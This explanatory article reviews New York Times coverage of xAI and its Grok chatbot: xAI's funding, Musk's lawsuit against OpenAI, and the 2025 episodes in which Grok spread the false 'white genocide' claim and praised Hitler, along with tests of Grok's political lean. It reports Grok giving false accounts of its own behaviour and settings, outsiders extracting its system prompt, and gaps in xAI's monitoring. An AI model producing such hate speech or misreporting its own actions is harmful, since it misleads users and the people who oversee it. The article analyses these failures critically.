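# The New York Times on Elon Musk, xAI and the Grok chatbot

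## xAI's founding, its money and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. It makes Grok, a chatbot that people can use in its own app or on X, the social network that Musk bought in 2022, when its name was still Twitter. The New York Times has covered the company's fundraising, Musk's long quarrel with the rival company OpenAI, and two episodes in 2025 in which Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations and, two months later, praised Hitler. Kate Conger and colleagues have reported the story for the newsroom. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci has written about Grok in the opinion pages, where writers argue a case of their own.

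The New York Times' *Grok Chatbot Mirrored X Users' 'Extremist Views' in Antisemitic Posts, xAI Says* (2025) mixes material of very different standing: xAI's own account of a faulty code update, a Financial Times report about fundraising, Musk's denial of that report, and a valuation that the Times had reported two months earlier.

### How Grok answers on X

Grok runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text until it can continue a passage plausibly. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, and the software picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the step. Training sets the numbers inside the model, and retraining on a large scale takes a lot of time and computing power.

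To turn the model into a chatbot, the company begins every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions on matters such as tone and which sources to trust. The model then continues a single text made up of the system prompt, the conversation so far and the user's new message. On X, a user tags Grok's account in a post and the account replies in public, where anyone can read and share the answer.

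Staff can rewrite a system prompt in minutes without retraining the model, and the new wording affects every later reply and can affect subjects its writers never had in mind. In May 2025 xAI disclosed that it instructed Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. The New York Times' *Employee's Change Caused xAI's Chatbot to Veer Into South African Politics* (2025) includes an exchange in which a user asked for biographical details about the actor Timothée Chalamet and Grok replied that it was cautious about mainstream sources on his career.

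Developers can also reach the model through an API, an interface that lets them send it questions and supply their own system prompt. Answers from the API may therefore differ from those of the X account even when the underlying model is the same, which matters to outsiders testing Grok.

### From OpenAI to xAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, as a nonprofit in 2015. His partners included Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, now its president. He left in 2018 for disputed reasons. Musk later testified that his co-founders had decided to start a for-profit arm and would not give him a fair share of it. Altman and Brockman testified that he had demanded control, stopped paying when they refused and tried to fold the venture into Tesla, his car company, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit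 mission* (2026). The New York Times gave a less detailed account in May 2025, reporting that Musk left, feuded with Altman and created xAI to compete directly with him.

Musk pitched Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considered "woke". In April 2023 he told Fox News he wanted to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI", and xAI was still using nearly the same phrase for Grok two years later. Asplund (2026), in *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*, describes the commercial version of the pitch as a "free speech" ChatGPT with deep ties to X.

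### The money

To compete with OpenAI, xAI had to buy data centers full of specialized chips. It announced $6 billion from investors in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December. In March 2025 Musk merged the company with X in an exchange of shares. He announced valuations of $80 billion for xAI and $33 billion for X after subtracting its debts. Because he controlled both companies, no independent buyer had tested either valuation.

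That May, the Times reported that xAI was in talks to raise money at a valuation of up to $120 billion. In July the Financial Times reported an attempt to raise money at $200 billion. Musk denied it, writing on X that xAI "has plenty of capital", and The New York Times relayed both the report and the denial without taking a side. Valuations under discussion are bargaining positions, so neither newspaper's figure can be checked as the price of a completed round could be. In January 2026 xAI raised $20 billion at a valuation of $230 billion, as Singh reported in *Elon Musk merges SpaceX and xAI in USD 1.25 trillion deal* (2026). That makes Musk's denial look less credible, though it does not show that the deal the Financial Times described existed in July.

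xAI then stopped being an independent company. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, announced on its website that it had acquired xAI. Some headlines called the deal a combination or a merger, but SpaceX was the buyer and it paid in stock. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter for the two halves of that sum, $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI. Investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, according to the Reuters report in Profit's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). Musk was again on both sides of the table.

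It is hard to say how much business supported these prices. Asplund estimates that xAI and X together had annualized revenue of about $3.8 billion at the end of 2025, 38 times the 2024 figure of about $100 million. But the 2024 figure dates from before xAI owned X, so much of the growth is probably revenue that X already had before the merger.

The purchase opened a route to the stock market. *xAI Blasts Off*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Times report that SpaceX hoped to raise about $50 billion by selling shares to the public, possibly as early as June. By early June SpaceX intended to raise at least $75 billion, according to *SpaceX即将上市 拆分三大业务并整合AI资产* (2026), a column on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The shares did begin trading in June, on the 12th, and within days had risen more than 56 percent above the $135 offer price, as TechSpot reported in *SpaceX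 acquires AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026).

SpaceX's AI division holds Grok, X and the data centers. Management told prospective investors that AI made up 93 percent of the company's total potential market. The columnist at Huxiu was less impressed by Grok, which cost $30 a month against $20 for ChatGPT or Claude, and said he would cancel it first of the three. He also doubted that SpaceX needs its own model, and pointed to its contracts to rent computing power to two of Grok's competitors, Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month and Google for $920 million a month. That is one subscriber's opinion, but the contracts show that the division can earn a great deal from AI without Grok.

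By September 2026 the Associated Press was calling the business SpaceXAI, with Musk as its chief executive, in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Ownership may soon change again. In late November Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*, citing the Financial Times, that directors were negotiating a merger of SpaceX and Tesla and aimed to reach a deal before the end of the year. Musk then held about 84 percent of the votes at SpaceX, so he still controlled xAI after SpaceX went public.

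### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024. He withdrew that suit in June without explanation and filed a similar one in federal court in August, as Fortune (2025) recounted. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and his central claim was breach of charitable trust. Under that principle, someone who accepts money for a specific charitable purpose must keep using it for that purpose. Musk said he had given the money on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source, meaning it would publish its technology, and that it would stay a nonprofit. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes the judge's summary of those conditions. A second claim, unjust enrichment, held that Altman and Brockman had personally profited from the change and should give up the gains. Musk also accused Microsoft, OpenAI's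 largest backer, of aiding the breach.

OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this. It countersued in April 2025. The Hill quotes OpenAI's lawyers as writing that Musk had made it "his project to take down OpenAI" and to build a direct competitor.

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, writing that whether a charitable trust had ever existed "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She also saw evidence that Musk had once considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. But she offered an early trial because of the public interest, and in January 2026 she refused to dismiss the claim. Musk dropped his fraud claims two days before the trial opened in Oakland on 27 April, according to AI Law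 Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

Reports differ on how much money Musk sought. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, gives $150 billion and says he also sought to undo the company's for-profit structure. The Daily Journal gives $134 billion, the part of OpenAI's value that a damages expert for Musk traced to Musk's donations. Musk asked that the money go to OpenAI's charitable arm and that Altman leave the board, according to the Associated Press report in OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

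At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, meaning that it had trained its own model to imitate them. Musk, who had promoted xAI's Grok as the antidote to chatbots like ChatGPT, answered "partly" under oath and said that AI companies generally do this, according to AI Law Wiki.

The case was decided on whether Musk had sued in time. The law allows three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so his August 2024 filing could cover only breaches since August 2021. OpenAI's lawyers argued that any breach was too old, because Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed the cap on investors' profits. The Daily Journal reported that Gonzalez Rogers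 had twice declined to end the case on this ground because the dispute depended on facts that a jury should weigh.

On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. His damages expert was already on the stand for the next phase when the clerk interrupted to say that the jury had a verdict. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have decided otherwise, but she adopted the finding at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

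The jurors never reached the rest of the verdict form, and no court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust or whether Altman and Brockman breached it. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo called the ruling technical. Savitt called it substantive and told reporters that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". That goes too far for a verdict about dates, though the jurors did have to reject Musk's account of when the breach happened and when he learned of it. Musk went further than Savitt, writing on X that nobody following the case could doubt that the two men had stolen a charity and that the only question was when. The jury did not decide whether they had stolen one.

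Reporters at Bay City News had ChatGPT and Grok decide the case, giving them the jury instructions, the verdict form and more than 30 of their own articles. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that ChatGPT's verdict was for Musk and Grok's was against him on everything. One run on each chatbot proves very little, but it is at least one example of Grok not favoring its owner.

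Musk announced the day after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports only this announcement, though its headline implies that he had already appealed. The trial had covered three of Musk's dozens of claims, and appeals normally wait until the trial court has dealt with all of them, so Molo planned to ask for permission to appeal immediately. Published coverage does not establish whether he obtained it or whether Musk has filed. The judge suggested that an appeal was unlikely to succeed because the timing was a question of fact and she saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer.

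In July 2026 Musk won an order in the same case that could bring his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft before the court, as Swift and Wilts reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (2026). That month xAI also filed a notice of appeal in a separate lawsuit, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI had accused OpenAI of inducing a former xAI engineer to steal trade secrets, and a San Francisco judge dismissed the suit in June.

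### The Times's own suit against OpenAI

The Times was itself suing two of the defendants in Musk's case, OpenAI and Microsoft, while it reported on that case. It had sued them in December 2023 for copyright infringement, alleging that they had used its articles to train their models without permission. Both companies deny the claims.

Times articles about OpenAI often disclose the newspaper's own lawsuit against the company in a sentence in parentheses. The May 2025 article on Grok and South Africa discusses OpenAI's history and quotes Altman, but the copy in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports on AI failures, has no disclosure. That copy also lacks a byline, so the archive may have dropped both. The July 2025 article does not mention OpenAI, so it needed no disclosure. The lawsuit gives the Times no obvious motive to be hard on Grok. If it biased the paper's coverage at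 all, it more likely did so against OpenAI, and so in Musk's favor.

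## Grok's two failures of 2025 and xAI's explanations

In February 2025, three months before the South Africa replies, X users found a line in Grok's system prompt instructing it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the line was real, as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had added it without asking anyone, and that Musk was not involved.

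xAI took the line out once users pointed to it. Babuschkin concluded that the system was working as it should, because xAI let users see the prompt. That is fair as far as detection goes. But by his own account a single employee could rewrite the instructions of a public chatbot, and it took strangers to notice.

### The South Africa replies

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the system prompt of Grok's account on X. Users noticed that afternoon. When one asked how often the streaming service HBO Max had changed its name, Grok answered "twice", then began discussing "white genocide" in South Africa. Another asked about a baseball pitcher's reported pay and got a reply about South Africa that didn't mention baseball. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) describes a reply that explained a message from Pope Leo XIV in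 terms of the video game Fortnite, then turned to attacks on white farmers. Within a few hours the replies stopped and someone deleted many of them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

The genocide claim is false. A South African court called it "imagined" in 2025, and theft appears to be the motive for most farm attacks, according to police data. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, has promoted the claim. That same week, the United States took in a group of white South Africans as refugees. Competitors and AI researchers accused xAI of making Grok reflect Musk's politics.

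The New York Times wrote that the change had caused Grok to "falsely insist" that a genocide was under way, but the replies that reporters published are more hedged. The newspaper shortened the HBO Max reply with an ellipsis. The missing words, which Nolan and Smith print, include a sentence saying that courts and experts attributed the attacks to general crime. Grok then said it was "skeptical of both narratives". This is still a bad answer, because it treats a debunked claim as one side of an open question, but Grok did not insist that the claim was true. Some of the deleted replies may have gone further.

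xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. On Thursday evening it posted that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", against the company's policies and values. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

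The Times's headline blamed an employee. In the passages that Platformer quotes, xAI wrote that its review process "was circumvented" but did not say by whom. An employee is the natural reading, but that could mean a junior programmer or someone whom nobody at the company would refuse. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* pointed out that xAI gave no names and no technical detail about the change or how it got past review.

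Users kept finding strange answers. In one that the Times reported, Grok put the chance that the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump was at least partly staged at 60 to 70 percent. In another, Grok suggested that someone had manipulated the official count of Jews killed in the Holocaust for "political narratives". The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI did not say whether the Holocaust answer came from the unauthorized change of 14 May. Members of Congress later wrote in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, that the company had blamed that change for the answer. xAI had mentioned only "a political topic".

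A more likely cause is the "extremely skeptical" instruction, which xAI acknowledged. A chatbot that applies the instruction without judgment will challenge historians' claims as readily as those of entertainment reporters. If that is what happened, xAI had approved the instruction that led to the Holocaust answer, and a check against unauthorized edits would not have blocked it.

### Grok's accounts of itself

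Many people tried to find out what had happened in May by asking Grok. Zeynep Tufekci got it to output the instruction that someone had supposedly added, and in her May column for the Times she explained why the text could be either the real prompt or an invention. Grok can copy from its system prompt when a user asks, but if there is nothing to copy, it will still produce a plausible instruction. A reader outside xAI cannot tell the two apart from one answer. Identical wording in many separate conversations would be better evidence.

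Nolan and Smith also asked Grok for an explanation. It replied that its creators had told it to accept the genocide as real, and that the problem "has since been addressed". If xAI had already removed the instruction, Grok could no longer read it, and its confident account must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from the question itself or from X, where the leading theory was already that someone had planted an instruction. That theory was roughly right, since xAI confirmed that a prompt change was to blame, though it never confirmed the wording.

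Grok's statements about itself became less reliable in July. *No Grok No*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces an exchange in which a user accused xAI of changing the code to bias Grok's answers, and Grok replied that "No code was changed for bias". But xAI had just rewritten Grok's prompt. After the antisemitic posts, Grok denied having praised Hitler, according to a CNBC report listed in the AI Incident Database's *Grok Chatbot Reportedly Posts Antisemitic Statements Praising Hitler on X*.

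### The antisemitic posts

Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media". On 21 June he asked X users for "divisive facts" to train it on, meaning things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists some of the replies, including claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that COVID-19 vaccines had killed millions. On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly".

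That weekend xAI added lines to Grok's published prompt. One told it to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and another told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate well. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) dates the change to Sunday 6 July. So does The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, an article on the Times's later test of Grok's political answers. A programmer quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025) dated it to Monday.

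On Tuesday 8 July an X account under the name Cindy Steinberg cheered the deaths of children in the Texas floods and called them "future fascists". The account was a fake, set up to provoke outrage. Grok replied, pointing out the Jewish surname and adding "every damn time", an antisemitic meme. A user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, and Grok named Hitler. When asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps, and called this "effective".

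Elsewhere Grok called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game villain, and suggested ways to break into an X user's house and sexually assault him, as Jewish Insider reported. The members of Congress counted more than 100 repetitions of one neo-Nazi trope within an hour.

xAI switched the account's replies off at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time. About an hour later a post on the account announced that xAI was removing the "inappropriate posts" and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted. X deleted some of the posts that evening, and xAI removed the "politically incorrect" guideline, as The New York Times reported in *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Shares Antisemitic Posts on X* (2025). Neither company answered the newspaper's requests for comment.

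### Competing explanations

The first explanation came from Grok itself, which posted on 8 July that "Elon's recent tweaks just dialed down the woke filters." The Times relayed this without warning readers how little a chatbot can know about its own settings. Musk had announced the improvements four days earlier, so Grok could have mentioned them without inside knowledge. By about 6 p.m. Eastern time, it was calling the posts an error from "an earlier model iteration", which contradicts what xAI said later.

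xAI deleted the guideline that evening, which suggested that it suspected the guideline was to blame. The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated".

xAI published its full account on 12 July, with an apology for "horrific behavior". The New York Times reported the main points, and an unofficial copy on the Dutch website *Groks instructies* has nearly all of the text. A code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt, and they stayed there for 16 hours. They described Grok as "maximally based", slang for being true to oneself that the far right has taken up as praise for anti-"woke" remarks.

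The company then ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see which caused the behavior. It blamed three instructions, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes in full. Grok was to tell it like it is and not fear offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the user's post, and to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. xAI wrote that these instructions led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and reinforce any hate speech already in a thread. In August, Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, told House members that the failure was "a bug, plain and simple" and that nobody had altered the model or its training data, according to Jewish Insider.

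Musk's explanation and the company's are compatible. An instruction to match users' tone makes a chatbot compliant, and people who want outrage can exploit that. But Musk left out that xAI's own software had supplied the instruction. The timing also suggests that the update xAI blamed was the main cause, rather than the guideline, because the guideline went in before the update and the published praise of Hitler dates from the hours after the update. But xAI wrote that the update "appended" the old lines, so Grok was probably given the new guideline and the old instructions together. xAI did not list the guideline among the causes or say whether it had tested the combination.

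It also did not explain why the old instructions did so much damage in July, when xAI had used them before, apparently without a comparable outburst. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read passes on a theory from Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, that X was already quietly running the next model, Grok 4. Walls's evidence is that the account answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk, and that Grok 4 turned out to consult Musk's posts. This evidence is thin, and the theory conflicts with Lim's letter. The new guideline, or more people baiting the bot, would explain the outburst just as well.

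Mirroring does not explain how the Steinberg exchange began either. The fake account posed as a left-wing extremist gloating over dead white children, so a bot that copied its tone would have gloated too. Grok instead attacked the account and singled out its surname. None of the three instructions mentions Jews, so the antisemitism must have come from other posts that Grok was reading or from the model itself. A group of House members asked in July why an observer should not conclude that the posts reflected Grok's training data. xAI's answer, that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", addresses what changed on 7 July but not where Grok had learned the material.

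### Could the May promises have caught it?

Publishing the prompts could not have exposed the update. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025), Willison found that the line about "telling it like it is" appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI updated that collection by hand, so the prompt on GitHub could differ from the one Grok received without any outsider knowing. Publication did expose the weekend's guideline, which reporters had written about by the morning of 8 July, but xAI kept the guideline until after the Hitler posts.

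Review had a better chance of catching the July change. xAI had promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without approval, but this change was a code update that brought in old text as a side effect. A reviewer who read only the new code could have missed it, but comparing the complete prompt before and after the update would have shown the extra lines. In its July account, xAI described extensive testing before releases but did not say whether anyone had run those tests on this update. On 21 July, the members of Congress asked what checks xAI had actually introduced since May.

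Monitoring should have worked whatever the cause. xAI said its staff saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately, but Grok's account kept posting until 3:13 p.m., more than three hours later. After a public failure in May, the obvious course would have been to switch off the replies before looking for the cause.

xAI did keep publishing prompts. In November 2025 its collection covered Grok 4, Grok 3 and the X account, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), which found no such openness at the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

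### Tufekci's case against language models

Tufekci returned to Grok in July to argue that the fault lies in language models generally. In a column that a Washington State newspaper reprinted as *'Garbage in, garbage out' behind AI's Nazi meltdown*, she calls them "plausibility engines" and points out that their training data can include the vilest parts of the internet. Training a model only on the best science would not make it reliable, she argues, because plausible statements can still be false. A system prompt is a set of guidelines, so a company can use one to nudge a model but cannot control the model as a programmer controls ordinary software.

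She offers three comparisons. Microsoft's early chatbot Tay quickly began posting racist and antisemitic messages, and the company rushed to shut it down. Google told its Gemini model not to make its pictures of people too white and male, and the model produced images of Black Nazis and female popes. Researchers gave OpenAI's chatbot extra training, called fine-tuning, on a small set of examples about an unrelated matter. It then praised Hitler, vowed to enslave humanity and tried to trick users into harming themselves.

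The fine-tuning result is the most striking of these, but it matches Grok only loosely, because fine-tuning changes the model itself and xAI says that only the instructions changed in July. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that it is broad but uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning can predict some of the differences between its later answers. That gives Tufekci some support, since it suggests that part of the bad behavior depends on what the model had already learned.

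Gemini is the closer parallel because its instruction had consequences its writers did not want. The company also chose that instruction, which is the main reply to Tufekci. Platformer had argued in May that chatbots ultimately "express what their creators tell them to", whatever values lie in their training data. Its example was a version of Anthropic's Claude that brought the Golden Gate Bridge into answers about almost anything after engineers amplified the model's internal representation of the bridge. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond, and that a company that turns up the dial for political incorrectness will get a great deal of it.

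The reply is the stronger argument about the July posts. Tufekci is right that nobody can predict exactly what a sentence in a prompt will do, and her point explains why Grok had Nazi material to draw on. But xAI wrote the sentence about offending people and restored it in an update. If prompts are that unpredictable, a company has more reason to test them before millions of people see the results.

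Grok's problems continued after xAI deleted the old instructions. On 9 July xAI launched Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document on a model's tests and risks. According to Tufekci, when users asked it to name in one word the group most responsible for mass migration to the West, it answered "Jews". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reported that its prompt still allowed politically incorrect statements. A week after the Hitler posts, xAI explained another fault in a statement that Willison quotes, saying that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme.

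## What the Times measured: Grok's political answers and its sexualized images

A gradual shift in Grok's ordinary political answers is harder to notice than the extreme Hitler posts, because each user sees only a few of the answers. The New York Times tried to measure such a shift in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (September 2025), and in January 2026 it counted the sexualized images that Grok had posted on X. The reporters gathered their own data for both articles, so they did not have to rely on xAI's account.

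### The 41 questions

Reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago. They included system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, which let them compare the answers, as The Decoder explained. They also asked the questions without any xAI prompt.

Between May and 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. The answers to about a third moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage of the article reprinted by FlowingData, a statistics website. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that an update just after the antisemitic posts moved the answers well to the left, and that xAI reversed it within days. Grok's answer on the number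 of genders changed from "potentially infinite" on 8 July to two under the prompt of 11 July, with the earlier idea described as "subjective fluff".

Some answers changed soon after Musk complained about them. In June an X user asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, and Grok replied that right-wing violence had been "more frequent and deadly". Musk called this a "major fail" and "objectively false" and said he was working on it, The Daily Beast reported. Under the prompt of 6 July, Grok's answer to the Times was that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents". That answer omits deaths, although several studies support the claim that right-wing violence kills more people.

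On 10 July Grok named "societal polarization fueled by misinformation and disinformation" as the biggest current threat to Western civilization, in a reply that Latin Times printed. Musk apologized for the "idiotic response" and promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a favorite theme of Musk's, according to WBUR (2025).

Without xAI's prompt, Grok gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. The Decoder concluded that the slant of the public Grok came from deliberate editorial choices.

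### What replaying old prompts can show

This is a good way to find out what a prompt does. If the reporters kept the model fixed and changed only the prompt, any consistent difference in the answers must come from the prompt. But neither The Decoder nor heise online names the model, and xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, in the middle of the period under test. If the reporters also changed models between dates, their result mixes the effects of the prompt and retraining.

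These accounts also do not say how many times the reporters asked each question, which matters because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. heise online says "repeatedly", and eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) says the newspaper analyzed thousands of responses. If there were six versions of Grok, two thousand responses would be about eight per question for each version, enough to detect a large change but not a subtle one. The accounts also do not explain who or what decided that an answer had moved right, or how far it had to move to count.

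The count alone is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose 21 of the 41 answers moved right, the smallest possible majority, and 14 moved left. If each of those 35 answers had been equally likely to move either way, at least 21 would have moved right about one time in six. The split by subject is a better reason to doubt that this was chance, since economic answers moved right and social ones moved left.

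Replayed answers can also differ from the ones people saw on X. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to answer the question about political violence "without neutral statistics", yet the live account answered it directly in June. xAI may have changed the prompt in between, but the live account could also draw on the surrounding thread and on searches. The reporters probably took the prompts from xAI's public collection. If so, they could not have tested the old instructions that xAI blamed for the Hitler posts, because xAI never published those there.

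The test does not show why xAI rewrote its prompts. The evidence about motive comes from Musk's posts. It is strong for the fertility answer, because he promised a fix by morning and the new answer was one of his favorite subjects. It is weaker for the 41 questions as a whole. Grok's answers on abortion moved left, which Musk is unlikely to have wanted, since he thought Grok was too "woke". "It's not that easy to control," the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told the Times. xAI openly wants Grok to differ from its rivals. A spokesperson told Fox News that a later version, Grok 4.20, was "the only non-woke AI in existence".

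Comparing prompts on a single model would not reveal the effect of changes in training. If xAI did train Grok on the "divisive facts" that Musk requested in June, the effect would be present under every prompt.

*How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* used Grok without a prompt as its neutral baseline. The Times noted that studies place most major chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, left of center, so an unprompted Grok that resembles them is neutral only compared with the Grok on X. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on detecting ideological bias, instead used xAI's own Grok 4 prompt as the neutral version and compared it with an altered one.

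### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

Grok could also arrive at Musk's opinions without being told to. Two days after Grok 4's release, Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked the model whom it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and demanded a one-word answer. Grok 4 displays a summary of its reasoning as it works, and here the summary showed a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, with the explanation that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". Grok then answered "Israel".

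Willison got this result on his first attempt and knew of two similar cases, but it did not happen every time. For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments.

The system prompt was the most obvious possible cause. Willison had Grok output its prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk, which is evidence against eWeek's claim that xAI had told Grok to give extra weight to his posts. The output was probably genuine, because it contained guidelines that xAI had already published. Willison guessed that Grok looked up Musk's views whenever a user asked for its own because it had inferred a connection from the facts that xAI built it and Musk owns xAI.

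xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Two days before, a note in the prompt had already called the behavior undesirable and added that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025). So xAI itself placed part of the cause in the model, and the new line was a stopgap. A test that varies only the prompt could easily miss behavior of this kind, especially if the model cannot search during the test.

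### Other tests of Grok's lean

Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. That supports the Times's finding that Grok moved, though results from other tests differ on where it ended up.

In *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, Promptfoo, a company that makes testing software, required Grok 4 and three rivals to agree or disagree with political statements in one sentence, without hedging. All four came out left of center, and Grok was the most prone to extreme positions. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put Grok 4.1 and seven other models through 20 role-play scenarios on subjects such as unions and health care. Three language models then scored the replies on a scale from -100, fully right-wing, to 100, fully left-wing. Grok averaged -7.81, and the others averaged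 between about 25 and 39.

Grok's scores varied so much between scenarios that its average does not differ significantly from zero. To check the judges, Khetan and Khetan had them score a deliberately balanced response, which averaged 15.5, so zero was not really the middle of the scale. Measured from 15.5, Grok was about 23 points to the right and Llama, the most left-leaning model, about 23 points to the left. A single control response is a weak baseline, and the paper also gives two other averages for Grok, -17.84 and -22.7. All three averages are to the right, and Grok's opposition to a carbon tax and a $25 minimum wage is consistent with what the Times found on economic questions.

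Unlike the Times, Anthropic measured how well a chatbot presents and engages with opposing views, and how often it refuses to answer. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Grok 4 scored 96 percent, ahead of Anthropic's own Claude models at 95 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 89. The two sets of results are compatible, because a chatbot can argue both sides well on request and still lean one way when a user asks for its own opinion.

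The tests may also disagree because the wording of a question suggests who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) asked models which answer the person behind a standard test question would want, and 75 percent of the time the models chose the answer associated with Democrats. When the researchers presented the user as a conservative, the models' apparent left lean shrank sharply and in several cases reversed. A system prompt about "politically incorrect" claims might work partly by suggesting a conservative audience.

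Grok seems to respond to hints about its user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok was the only system whose answers about guns changed with the user's stated views on abortion. Grok 3, tested in February 2026, took a position on abortion in 8 percent or fewer of its first answers, while Grok 4.3, tested in July, was more willing to answer conservatives. The change is consistent with Musk's public statements, but the paper notes that outsiders cannot tell whether xAI intended it.

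Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, offers a much larger body of Grok's writing. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four language models rate its articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world alongside the Wikipedia versions. The models rated 39 percent of the Grokipedia articles as biased, against 29.7 percent for Wikipedia. Even Grok rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia, though by the smallest margin. Grokipedia's articles were more favorable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favorable to those from parties that support gay rights.

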